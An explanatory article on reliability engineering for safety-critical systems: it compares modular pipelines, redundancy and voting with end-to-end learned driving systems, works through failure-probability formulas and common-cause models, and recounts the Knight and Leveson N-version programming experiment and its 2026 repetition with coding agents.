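# Modular redundancy versus end-to-end learning in safety-critical AI systems

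## What do modular, redundant and end-to-end mean?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as the flight computer of an airliner or the software that steers a driverless car. Engineers can divide the system's work among separate parts, install several complete systems that check or outvote one another, or train a single neural network to turn sensor readings directly into actions. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting a large set of numerical weights on examples. People who debate which design is more reliable tend to call the first two "modular" and the last "end-to-end". These terms are too broad, because "modular" covers both dividing a task and duplicating it, which have opposite effects on reliability, and "end-to-end" describes a way of training that works with or without separate parts.

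### Splitting a task and duplicating it

A module is a part of a system with its own defined input, output and function. In a pipeline, each module works on the output of the one before. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists the five usual modules of a self-driving car. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Perception finds the objects and lanes in the data, prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. This design lets engineers trace a driving error to the module at fault by inspecting what passed between the modules, and they can then replace that module independently of the others, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out.

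Splitting a system into modules lets errors accumulate along the chain. Suppose that each of the five modules gives the right output 99.9% of the time and that they fail independently. The chance that all five are right is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, so the chain contains an error in about one case in 200, compared with one in 1,000 for each module. To bring the whole chain back to 99.9%, engineers would have to raise every module to about 99.98%.

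Whether the modules fail independently makes little difference to this result. All five would be right 99.5% of the time if they never erred on the same case, and 99.9% of the time if they always erred on the same cases. Shared failures therefore don't make a pipeline less reliable, and may make it more reliable.

None of this proves that splitting is a mistake. A single network that does the whole job won't necessarily reach 99.9% either, and a narrow task may be easier to get right than a broad one. An error in the chain also doesn't always lead to a bad action. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates a fault (the cause, such as a broken chip or a mistaken line of code) from an error (a wrong state inside the system) and a failure (wrong service to the user). Many errors never become failures, because a later step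 overwrites the wrong value or never uses it. If perception loses a cyclist for one video frame, a prediction module that carries the cyclist's track forward to the next frame corrects the error. Kapse describes the opposite case, in which a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

The calculation also leaves out information lost between modules. Kapse notes that an object detector typically passes on a box and a class label and drops the rest of the scene, so every module can meet its own specification while the car still does the wrong thing. The 99.5% is therefore only the share of cases in which no module has erred, and the car's actual performance could be higher or lower.

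Redundancy means having more than one component or channel working in parallel, each able to do the same job, where a channel is a complete path from input to output. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator for aircraft manufacturers, defines redundancy as the presence of more than one *independent* means of accomplishing a function. If two channels each fail once in a thousand cases and either can do the job alone, both fail together once in a million, provided that their failures are independent. If the same inputs defeat both channels, the pair fails once in a thousand cases, as often as a single channel would.

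A designer must also choose how to combine the outputs. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) lists the simple rules. The system can report an object when either of two detectors does (logical OR) or only when both do (logical AND). With OR, it misses fewer pedestrians than with AND but brakes more often for objects that aren't there. Requiring agreement from M out of N sources, such as two out of three, can reduce both kinds of mistake if the sources fail separately.

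Many pipelines contain some redundancy. A car with both cameras and lidar can detect an obstacle in two ways, but if a single planning module uses their combined data, that module's errors still reach the wheels unchecked.

### Five designs and one pedestrian

End-to-end learning means training all stages from sensor input to action together against one final objective, such as matching what a good human driver did. During training, software compares the system's action with the desired one and passes a correction backward through every stage. Dragomir Anguelov of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, stressed that the phrase describes a training strategy, not an architecture, so a network can keep its modules and still learn end to end. That leaves at least five designs, which can be compared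 by how each handles a man carrying a large sheet of plywood who steps into the road from behind a parked van.

The oldest arrangement is a modular pipeline, whose parts are trained separately. Engineers train the perception module on labelled images and score it on whether its boxes and labels are right. Suppose a sheet of plywood hides most of a man, and a self-driving car's perception module labels him a static object. The prediction module then forecasts no movement, the planning module keeps the car in its lane, and the control module carries out that plan. One mistake has made the whole system fail, but engineers can later find the wrong label in the log and know which module to retrain.

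A jointly trained pipeline keeps the stages but uses the final driving error to adjust all of them. The stages don't have to communicate in categories that a programmer chose. Understanding AI describes a method in which the stages pass along each object as a learned list of numbers, which might encode the position of a pedestrian's head, arms and legs. Signs of moving legs below the plywood could then reach the planner and cause braking, even if no stage produced the label "pedestrian". This benefit depends on the training data including cases where keeping such information reduces the driving error. The stages also still run in series, so if the first stage loses all information about the man, later stages can't recover it from that moment's data.

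In a monolithic system, one trained network does everything, with no separately built channel or checker. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following vehicle from 1989. Kapse recounts that it fed a 30-by-32-unit camera image and a coarser laser range image through 29 hidden units to an output layer that set the steering. A modern successor has no interface where the man's legs could be lost or where an engineer could look for them. If the car drives on, the record contains an image, a steering command and many internal numbers with no agreed meaning.

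Many systems partly combine these designs. Cheng and colleagues describe networks that replace only some stages. For example, a network can turn an image into a few quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, for a conventional planner to use.

A fourth option is a network with a checker and a fallback. A checker accepts or rejects another component's output, and a fallback is the channel or manoeuvre that takes over after a rejection. Here the network again proposes to drive on. A separate routine compares the proposed path with the lidar measurements, detects a solid obstacle in the way, rejects the path and triggers an emergency stop. The routine cannot drive and does not need to identify the obstacle as a man. But it can fail by stopping the car unnecessarily or by accepting a bad path, and the fallback has to work when triggered.

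The most extensive form of redundancy runs several full channels and takes a vote. Suppose three channels each run from sensors to a proposed action, with different sensors or different training. If two propose braking and one proposes driving on, the voter, a component that selects the majority output, applies the brakes. The car would now hit the man only if two channels missed him at once or the voter failed. Voting on driving actions is harder than voting on a number such as airspeed, because one channel may brake while another steers around the man, and both may be right. Cheng and colleagues also describe combining parallel pipelines at each stage, so that the system could decide whether an object is present before any channel plans a path.

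These designs can be combined, because how a system is trained is a separate choice from whether it has a second path. For example, each of the three voting channels could be a pipeline or a monolithic network, and a jointly trained pipeline can be followed by a checker.

### Hardware faults and design faults

Whether a second path helps depends on the type of fault. A random hardware fault is a physical failure, such as a worn-out connection or a bit in memory flipped by radiation. A design fault is an error in a specification, a program or a trained model, and every copy has it.

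When three computers run the same trained network and vote on the output, two can outvote a third whose output is corrupted by a memory fault. But if the network has never learned to recognise a man behind plywood, all three miss him and the vote doesn't catch the error. According to Avižienis and colleagues, identical channels suit physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. They say that tolerating "solid" design faults, which reappear whenever the same conditions recur, requires separate designs and implementations.

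They make an exception for elusive design faults, which appear only under conditions that are hard to reproduce, such as a rare coincidence of timing. A system can handle these by returning to an earlier state and running the same program again. A trained network with fixed weights gains little from a retry, because the same image normally produces the same output. Copies of the network that use different cameras receive slightly different images and may occasionally disagree, which gives some protection, though it may be small.

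Identical hardware can also fail together. When several channels fail from one shared cause, it is called a common-cause failure. The sources the FAA lists include localised fire, loss of power, errors in design or maintenance, and a failed sensor that feeds several systems. The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent. Under this definition, three copies of one program that go wrong through the same mistake count as a single failure.

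Voting can also hide a failure, because the output stays correct when two working channels outvote a failed one. Avižienis and colleagues warn that this masking can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy. Practical systems therefore detect and report disagreements even when the majority is right.

### Reliability, availability and safety

"Fails less often" can mean several things. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, availability as readiness for correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A driverless taxi that stops working for one second in every hour is available more than 99.9% of the time but quite unreliable. Another that runs for 1,000 hours and then spends ten in the workshop is far more reliable, but available only 99% of the time. A taxi that pulls over at every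 unusual shadow may be very safe but useless as transport.

A car can usually respond to a failure by stopping, although stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is itself dangerous. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs more redundancy. Comparing the outputs of two channels can reveal that one of them is wrong, but not which one. A car can then brake, but an aircraft needs a way to identify the working channel, which must keep working until landing. A checker that can only shut down the network it supervises may therefore work well in a delivery vehicle but be no help in an airliner.

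### What failure-rate targets count

Regulators and standards bodies set numerical limits on acceptable failure. The best known, in FAA guidance, is an average probability of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, which is one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. In principle, analysts calculate this average by dividing the expected number of occurrences over the life of all aircraft of that type by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

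The one-in-a-billion figure was derived from an overall accident rate. In the 1960s, when certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde, the British aviation authority put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all system causes together. The authority later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA says its values are not accident-rate goals. Meeting the number is also not enough, because in general no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

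Cars are assessed differently, under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. It grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), with D the strictest. Texas Instruments (2020) gives the limit at level D as 10 FIT, or ten failures per billion hours. According to In Compliance Magazine, the metric covers violations of a safety goal (a top-level requirement such as "no unintended braking") caused by random hardware failures. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) describes the newer version of the metric as an average probability of failure per hour over the item's operating life.

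| Target | Upper limit per hour | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, major | about 1 in 100,000 | Each condition that significantly reduces safety margins |
| Aircraft, hazardous | about 1 in 10 million | Each condition that greatly reduces safety margins or may kill a few people |
| Aircraft, catastrophic | about 1 in a billion | Each condition that would cause multiple deaths |
| Car, ASIL B and C | 1 in 10 million | Safety-goal violations from random hardware failures |
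| Car, ASIL D | 1 in 100 million | Safety-goal violations from random hardware failures |

The figures for cars and aircraft count different events, so the last row does not show that cars are held to a standard ten times laxer. Comparing either figure with the five-module pipeline's 99.5% requires a conversion, because that percentage is per decision, not per hour. At one decision a second, it would mean 18 internal errors an hour, an unknown share of which would lead to failures.

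These calculations mostly exclude design faults. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains that manufacturers address systematic failures, which include design faults, through rigorous development processes and leave them out of the hardware figures. The FAA likewise uses "development assurance", a disciplined process of finding and correcting errors, when a system is too complex to test exhaustively. A car whose computers almost never break could therefore meet the 10 FIT limit even if its network never detects people carrying plywood across a road.

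## How much safer does voting make a system?

Engineers call a majority vote among three channels triple modular redundancy, or 2-out-of-3 voting. The standard calculation of its benefit assumes that the channels fail independently, so that one channel's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. On that assumption, voting can make a good system hundreds of times more reliable. If the channels share even a tenth of their failures, most of that gain disappears.

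### The formula for independent failures

Suppose that each channel gives a wrong output with probability p and that the voter always works. The vote goes wrong when exactly two channels fail or when all three do. Any of three pairs can fail while the remaining channel works, and each of these cases has probability p²(1 − p). All three channels fail with probability p³. The total is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

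John von Neumann gave this expression in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), on how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) worked out what it implies for computers that have to run without maintenance.

If each of three channels fails with probability p = 0.001, the majority vote fails about 3 times in a million, or about 330 times less often than a single channel. The advantage shrinks quickly as the channels get worse. At p = 0.1, the vote fails 2.8% of the time, less than a fourfold improvement. At p = 0.5 voting makes no difference, and above that it makes the system less reliable because the majority is usually wrong. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy can greatly improve a system that is already reliable but is of little use for an unreliable one.

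Where the vote takes place also matters. If a pipeline has five modules that each work 99.9% of the time, and any module error counts as a pipeline failure, three copies of the whole pipeline with one vote at the end fail about 74 times in a million. Voting after every module reduces this to about 15 in a million. The difference comes from cases where one copy goes wrong in perception and another in planning. Two of the three final outputs are then wrong, whereas voting after every module would have corrected each error before the next module used it.

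### How long the advantage lasts

Hardware failures accumulate over time, so p depends on how long the system has to run. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider units that fail permanently, at a constant rate, with no repair. If a unit's mean life is M, it is still working at time t with probability e^(−t/M). Putting this into the voting formula gives the triple a survival probability of

3e^(−2t/M) − 2e^(−3t/M).

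The triple and the single unit are equally likely to be working at t = M × ln 2, or about 0.69 of the mean life, when the single unit's chance of working has dropped to one half. After that, the triple is more likely than the single unit to have failed.

A computer with a mean life of 10,000 hours fails on about one in 1,000 ten-hour flights. A system of three such computers with voting fails on about three in a million. Without repair, the single computer and the voting system each have about a 50% chance of still working after 6,900 hours. After 10,000 hours, the single computer has a 37% chance and the voting system 31%. The voting system's mean life is shorter, about 8,300 hours, because any of its three computers could fail early, and once one has failed, both of the others must keep working.

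Triple redundancy therefore suits short missions with repairs in between. Replacing a dead unit after each flight restores the full benefit, provided the voter reports the failure. Lyons and Vanderkulk note that technicians can swap the faulty unit while the computer runs. Where repair is impossible, they recommend dividing the machine into many small modules and voting on each. A computer without redundancy has a 37% chance of running for its mean life without failing. Splitting it into 60 triplicated modules with perfect voters raises its chance of running that long to 95%.

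This time limit applies to physical failures. Design faults don't become more likely with age, so for a program or a trained network the useful figure for p is the probability of failure per input.

### The voter can fail too

Three outputs have to become one action, and a single component that does this can bring down the whole system. If the voter itself errs with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

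ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³),

according to von Neumann. Suppose that p is 0.001 and that the voter errs once in 10,000 cases. The system then fails about 103 times in a million, and the voter causes about 100 of those failures. The whole can never be more reliable than its last component. A voter is therefore worth having only if it is much more reliable than the channels, which is plausible for a circuit that compares three bits and less so for software that has to decide whether three driving plans are compatible.

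One remedy is to triplicate the voter. In the design that Lyons and Vanderkulk analyse, each copy of the next module has its own voter, so a broken voter spoils the input of only one copy, and the next round of voting corrects the result. But voters can also break, so adding more of them eventually lowers reliability. For a computer that has to run for its full mean life, with voters that are 99.9% reliable, the best achievable reliability is 98.8%, which takes about 1,000 modules and a machine six times the original size. A reliability of 95% takes only 67 modules and a machine 3.2 times the original size.

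Triplicating the voters also leaves the final step unprotected. If the car has one steering actuator, some component still has to combine the three voters' outputs into a single command.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

With two channels, the OR rule (1-out-of-2) misses fewer hazards than the AND rule (2-out-of-2) but raises more false alarms. The table shows the difference for an emergency brake whose channels err independently, each missing one hazard in 1,000 and raising a false alarm in one safe situation in 1,000.

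| Braking rule | Misses per million hazards | False alarms per million safe situations |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 1 | about 2,000 |
| 2-out-of-2 | about 2,000 | 1 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 3 | 3 |

Safe situations vastly outnumber hazards on a real road. If 100 in a million situations contain a hazard, the 1-out-of-2 car makes about 2,000 needless emergency stops per million situations, compared with about three for the 2-out-of-3 car. Both cars almost never miss a hazard, so the third channel mainly reduces false alarms, which are dangerous on a motorway.

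Two channels may be better than three for a machine that can always stop safely. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a protection system for an industrial plant in which either of two separate channels can order a shutdown. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compares a voting triple with a pair that takes the safe action whenever its channels disagree. If 90% of program versions are free of faults, at least one of a random pair is fault-free 99% of the time, while a random triple has a fault-free majority 97% of the time. If p is the probability that a version is faulty, and p is small, the risk of an unsafe failure is p² for the pair and about 3p² for the triple. The pair is therefore up to three times safer, but it shuts the machine down every time its channels disagree.

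A broken channel changes the voting rule in a 2-out-of-3 system. If one channel is stuck on "don't brake", both of the others have to call for braking, so the system becomes 2-out-of-2 and misses more hazards. If one is stuck on "brake", either of the others can trigger braking alone, so the system becomes 1-out-of-2 and raises many more false alarms. Designers have to decide in advance how the voter should count a channel that has stopped responding.

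Majority voting also treats a missed hazard and a false alarm as equally serious. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) describes a car with five decision modules. Four correctly identify an object as a plastic bag, the fifth mistakes it for a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. The same rule would overrule the fifth module if it were the only one to recognise a real person. A designer who worries more about missed pedestrians could let any two of the five modules trigger the brakes. With the error rates used above, this gives about 10 false alarms per million safe situations and 5 misses per trillion hazards. No road test could confirm a miss rate that low, and it depends entirely on the assumption that the five modules fail independently.

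### Voting when several answers are acceptable

Three channels always produce a majority on a yes-or-no choice such as whether to brake. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz for the driving-technology company Mobileye, uses this case to show how camera, radar and lidar can settle a disagreement about strong braking. It also points out that there may be no majority when three systems estimate where the lane is.

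Suppose the three estimates put the centre of the lane 10, 14 and 60 centimetres to the left of the car. No two match exactly, but a voter can treat values as equal when they differ by less than some tolerance. It will reject good estimates if the tolerance is too tight and accept bad ones if it is too loose. The voter can also take the middle value, here 14 centimetres, which works well when all channels measure the same quantity and at most one is far off.

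Choosing a manoeuvre is harder. Suppose a tyre lies in the road. One channel steers left around it without braking, another steers right without braking, and the third goes straight and brakes hard. All three plans may be safe. If the voter takes the middle value of each command separately, it gets no steering and no braking, and the car drives into the tyre at full speed. A voter for driving plans therefore has to choose one whole plan and keep to it, since it would be just as dangerous to keep switching between left and right.

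deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the outputs to a small set of commands, such as "brake" or "swerve left", before voting. This makes the outputs comparable, but the three channels facing the tyre would still give three different votes. Another of their suggestions is to let one channel propose an action and have the others validate it. The other channels then have to judge a plan that they wouldn't have chosen themselves, which is a different task from planning. Mobileye's answer is similar: a "guardian" checks the primary system's output and switches to a fallback if it finds that output invalid. Voting earlier, on whether there is an object in the road, avoids the difficulty but leaves the planner's own mistakes unchecked.

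Voting becomes harder still when the channels have to agree without a central voter. A component with a Byzantine fault behaves arbitrarily, which includes sending different information to different receivers. Suppose computers A, B and C exchange proposals, and B, which is faulty, sends "brake" to A and "drive on" to C. When C reports what it received, A has two conflicting accounts of B's proposal and can't tell whether B or C is at fault. The standard result, which deVadoss and Artzt apply to AI systems, is that tolerating f such faults takes at least 3f + 1 participants, of which 2f + 1 have to agree. For one fault, that means four computers and agreement among three. If every channel reports only to one working voter, three channels are enough for one fault, because the faulty channel can't send different information to different receivers.

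Their paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. The guarantee holds only while at most f participants are faulty. If four neural networks all misclassified the same pedestrian as a plastic bag, they would follow the protocol correctly and still agree to keep driving.

### When channels share some of their failures

Von Neumann himself considered it more realistic to assume that malfunctions depend on one another, and adopted independence because it was simpler. Engineers often correct for this with the beta factor. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines β as the probability that, if one channel fails, the other channels have also failed from a common cause. A fraction β of each channel's failures is thus common to all channels, and the rest are independent. A 2-out-of-3 system then fails with a probability of about

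βp + 3[(1 − β)p]².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, shared failures contribute 100 per million and independent ones about 2.4. The total is about 1 in 10,000, which is ten times better than one channel but 34 times worse than the formula for independent failures predicts. Adding a fourth or fifth channel would reduce only the 2.4, so the improvement over a single channel can't exceed 1/β, however many channels there are.

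Littlewood cites earlier work on hardware that put β between 0.07 and 0.4. At p = 0.001, 2-out-of-3 voting is about 14 times better than one channel if β is 0.07, and about 2.5 times better if β is 0.4. In one example he reports, a 2-out-of-3 system has to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If failures were independent, each channel could fail 18 times in 1,000. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each channel has to fail fewer than 5 times in 1,000.

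The model assumes β stays the same as the channels improve, but Littlewood doubts this. Suppose 100 of a channel's 1,000 failures per million are shared, and testing removes 800 of the others. Each channel then fails a fifth as often, but β has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 and the system still fails about 100 times in a million. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether real shared faults behave this way. β could also stay the same, since the methods that find separate faults may find shared ones equally well.

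### Inputs that are difficult for everyone

The beta factor describes how often channels fail together but not why. For design faults, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) offers an explanation. It analyses N-version systems, in which several versions of a program, built separately to the same specification, run together and vote. Even if the teams that write the versions never communicate, the versions generally don't fail independently, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

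The model's central quantity is θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. It can be thought of as the share of all programmers who would get that input wrong. Eckhardt and Lee assume that each version is an independent random draw from the same population of possible programs and that inputs arrive at random with fixed frequencies. They also assume a perfect voter, and they count the system as failed whenever a majority of versions fail, even if the wrong outputs differ and the voter could notice the disagreement.

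On any given input x, two versions drawn in this way fail together with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ, and so the failure probability of a single random version. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs from input to input. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. Versions written in complete isolation therefore still fail together more often than p² unless the difficulty is the same everywhere.

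Suppose that θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs and that no version fails on the rest. Then p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as before. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or 100 times in a million, whereas independent versions would do so once in a million. When the first version fails, the chance that the second also fails rises from 0.001 to 0.1, because versions fail only on the difficult inputs. For three versions, the voting formula applies to each input separately. The vote fails on difficult inputs with probability 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 0.028, and therefore on 0.01 × 0.028 of all inputs, or about 2.8 in 10,000. This is only 3.6 times better than a single version.

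The same p can produce very different results, depending on how the failures are spread over the inputs. In every row below, a single version fails 1,000 times in a million.

| Inputs on which versions can fail | θ on those inputs | Two versions fail together, per million | 2-out-of-3 vote fails, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 280 |
| 1 in 750 | 0.75 | 750 | 1,125 |
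| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The third row shows that voting can make failures more frequent. When most versions are wrong, the vote overrules the minority that is right. But the possible harm is small. With three versions, the vote in this model fails at most an eighth more often than a single version does on average, and the third row is the worst case.

Adding versions makes system failure less likely on inputs where θ is below one half and more likely where θ is above one half. As the number of versions grows, the system's failure probability approaches the share of inputs that more than half of all versions would get wrong, plus half the share that exactly half would get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case where p is 2 in 10,000 and no more than 10% of versions fail on any input. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure probability below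 one in a billion, but in their model it takes 17. They had no measurements of θ, so they chose figures they considered plausible.

Hardware can behave similarly, with the operating environment in place of the input. Littlewood describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which can provide enough cooling alone. If each pump fails 10% of the time independently, both fail 1% of the time. If instead 10% of environments are so harsh that every pump of that type fails, both fail 10% of the time and the second pump is useless.

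The model's formula gives the average over all pairs that might have been built, and a particular pair may be much better or worse. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini add that engineers can't normally estimate θ for a new system, because they would need many separately written versions. They conclude that engineers can't claim one failure in a million for a pair just because each version fails once in 1,000. Engineers have to measure the pair itself. The algebra doesn't require handwritten programs, so θ(x) could equally be the chance that a network from a random training run fails on x.

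### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee's result depends on drawing all versions from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this condition. They considered two development methods, A and B, which might use different programming languages or different kinds of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. The two versions are still independent draws, and on a given input they fail together with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

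P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult under method A also tend to be difficult under method B, and negative if they tend to be easy under B. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would. Requiring teams to use different methods, known as forced diversity, can therefore in principle do better than independence.

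Suppose again that methods A and B each have trouble with 1% of inputs, failing with probability 0.1 on those and never on the rest. If both have trouble with the same inputs, they fail together 100 times in a million, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If they share half of their difficult inputs, they fail together 50 times in a million, and if they share none, they never fail together. Independent failures would coincide once in a million, and to do at least that well, no more than 1% of the inputs that are difficult under A can also be difficult under B. A smaller reduction in overlap can still be worthwhile, because halving the overlap halves the number of joint failures.

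Negative dependence occurs in practice. Bishop reports an experiment with faults from early versions of reactor-protection programs, in which some pairs of faults coincided far less often than independence would predict. In the most strongly negative pairs, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so at least one of them was always correct. The same experiment also found pairs of faults that coincided far more often than chance, mostly because of problems in the requirements specification.

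Forced diversity can also make individual versions less reliable, which the covariance doesn't measure. If one team has to use a poorer language or a weaker sensor, its version is more likely to fail, and this may cancel the benefit of different weaknesses. The model also doesn't predict which methods will have different weaknesses. To find out how much the difficult inputs overlap, researchers have to build many versions for the same task and run them on the same inputs, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson did with 27 programs in the 1980s.

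## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Programs written by people who never communicate fail together far more often than chance would explain. An experiment with students in the 1980s showed this, and another in 2026 found the same for programs written by AI. Voting made failures about 19 times rarer for the students' programs and three times rarer for the AI-written ones. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made failures roughly 640 and 1,260 times rarer, respectively.

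### The launch-interceptor experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that reads up to 100 simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The decision depends on 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. The problem came from an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed.

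Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered questions only by email. The students all wrote their programs in Pascal. Each received 15 worked examples for debugging, and the finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because testing them all on the same cases could have removed the same faults from every program.

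They then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false results differed from the 28th program's. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events happened every ten minutes, a million would cover about 20 years of operation.

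The programs were individually reliable, averaging 702 failures per million inputs. Six of the 27 never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more versions should fail on the same input by chance. If version i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probability that no version fails is

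P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

If versions fail independently, the probability P₁ that exactly one fails on an input is the sum of the terms P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the failure rate of version i and P₀ is the probability that none fails. The probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Three or more versions failed on 704 of these inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

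In a preliminary analysis, every fault common to several programs appeared in programs from both universities, which suggests that students didn't make the same mistakes just because they had the same teachers. For example, one Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

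### What the programs got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Faults in only one program were often slips. One programmer typed the wrong index for a coordinate, which caused 1,297 failures.

The shared faults were subtler. One condition depends on whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can check by measuring the angle at one of them. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

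Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computer rounding made them give different answers in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one program fail because of it. A shared mistake therefore does not always lead to many shared failures.

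Different mistakes can also cause failures on the same inputs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced some of the coincident failures to errors that had no obvious logical connection. They concluded that certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are harder than others for all programmers. So engineers can't establish independence by checking that no two programs contain the same bug.

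### The critics and the reply

Supporters of N-version programming thought the experiment had not tested their method. Their leading figure, Avizienis (1990), describes a strict procedure in *Software Fault Tolerance*. A coordinating team keeps the programming teams apart, handles all questions in writing and records every exchange, so that it can later trace how a shared fault arose. The specification states what the program must do without suggesting how, and may require the teams to use different languages or algorithms. In his view, Knight and Leveson had measured only their own "casual programming process" and their classroom programmers.

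In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method Avizienis had published. Their programmers had worked in isolation, some 3,000 miles apart from each other. They also pointed out that their programs failed far less often than those in the earlier experiments by Avizienis's group for which failure rates were available. In one of those experiments, the average version failed on 27% of its test cases, though Knight and Leveson acknowledged that these cases may have been unusually hard.

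The critics also cited a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams wrote an aircraft landing program in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this was weak evidence of independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input and the UCLA group had not published how often its programs failed together. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which made the programs more alike. Knight and Leveson's own specification was short because it left the choice of algorithms to the programmers.

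More direct evidence came from a NASA study of 20 programs written at four universities, using a development method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the study's researchers included one of the critics and also found that failures were not independent. On average, a single version failed on 0.6% of inputs, and three versions voting together failed on 0.02%, a 30-fold reduction.

Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a failed vote. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that the system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make similar errors. If two versions fail in different ways, the voter finds no majority and can report a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has still failed, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. The appropriate definition depends on whether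 the machine can stop safely when its versions disagree.

A stricter process might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had no controlled comparison showing that it does. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied. They accepted that N-version programming could still be useful, but objected to relying on it for extremely low failure rates.

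### The same specification, given to coding agents

Writing many versions of a program used to be expensive, but coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct code, have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used these agents to repeat the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They tested 69 combinations of agent, model and language, drawn from five agent systems (including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex), 23 language models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Each combination made one attempt.

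Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200-case acceptance test. The other 48 ran on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

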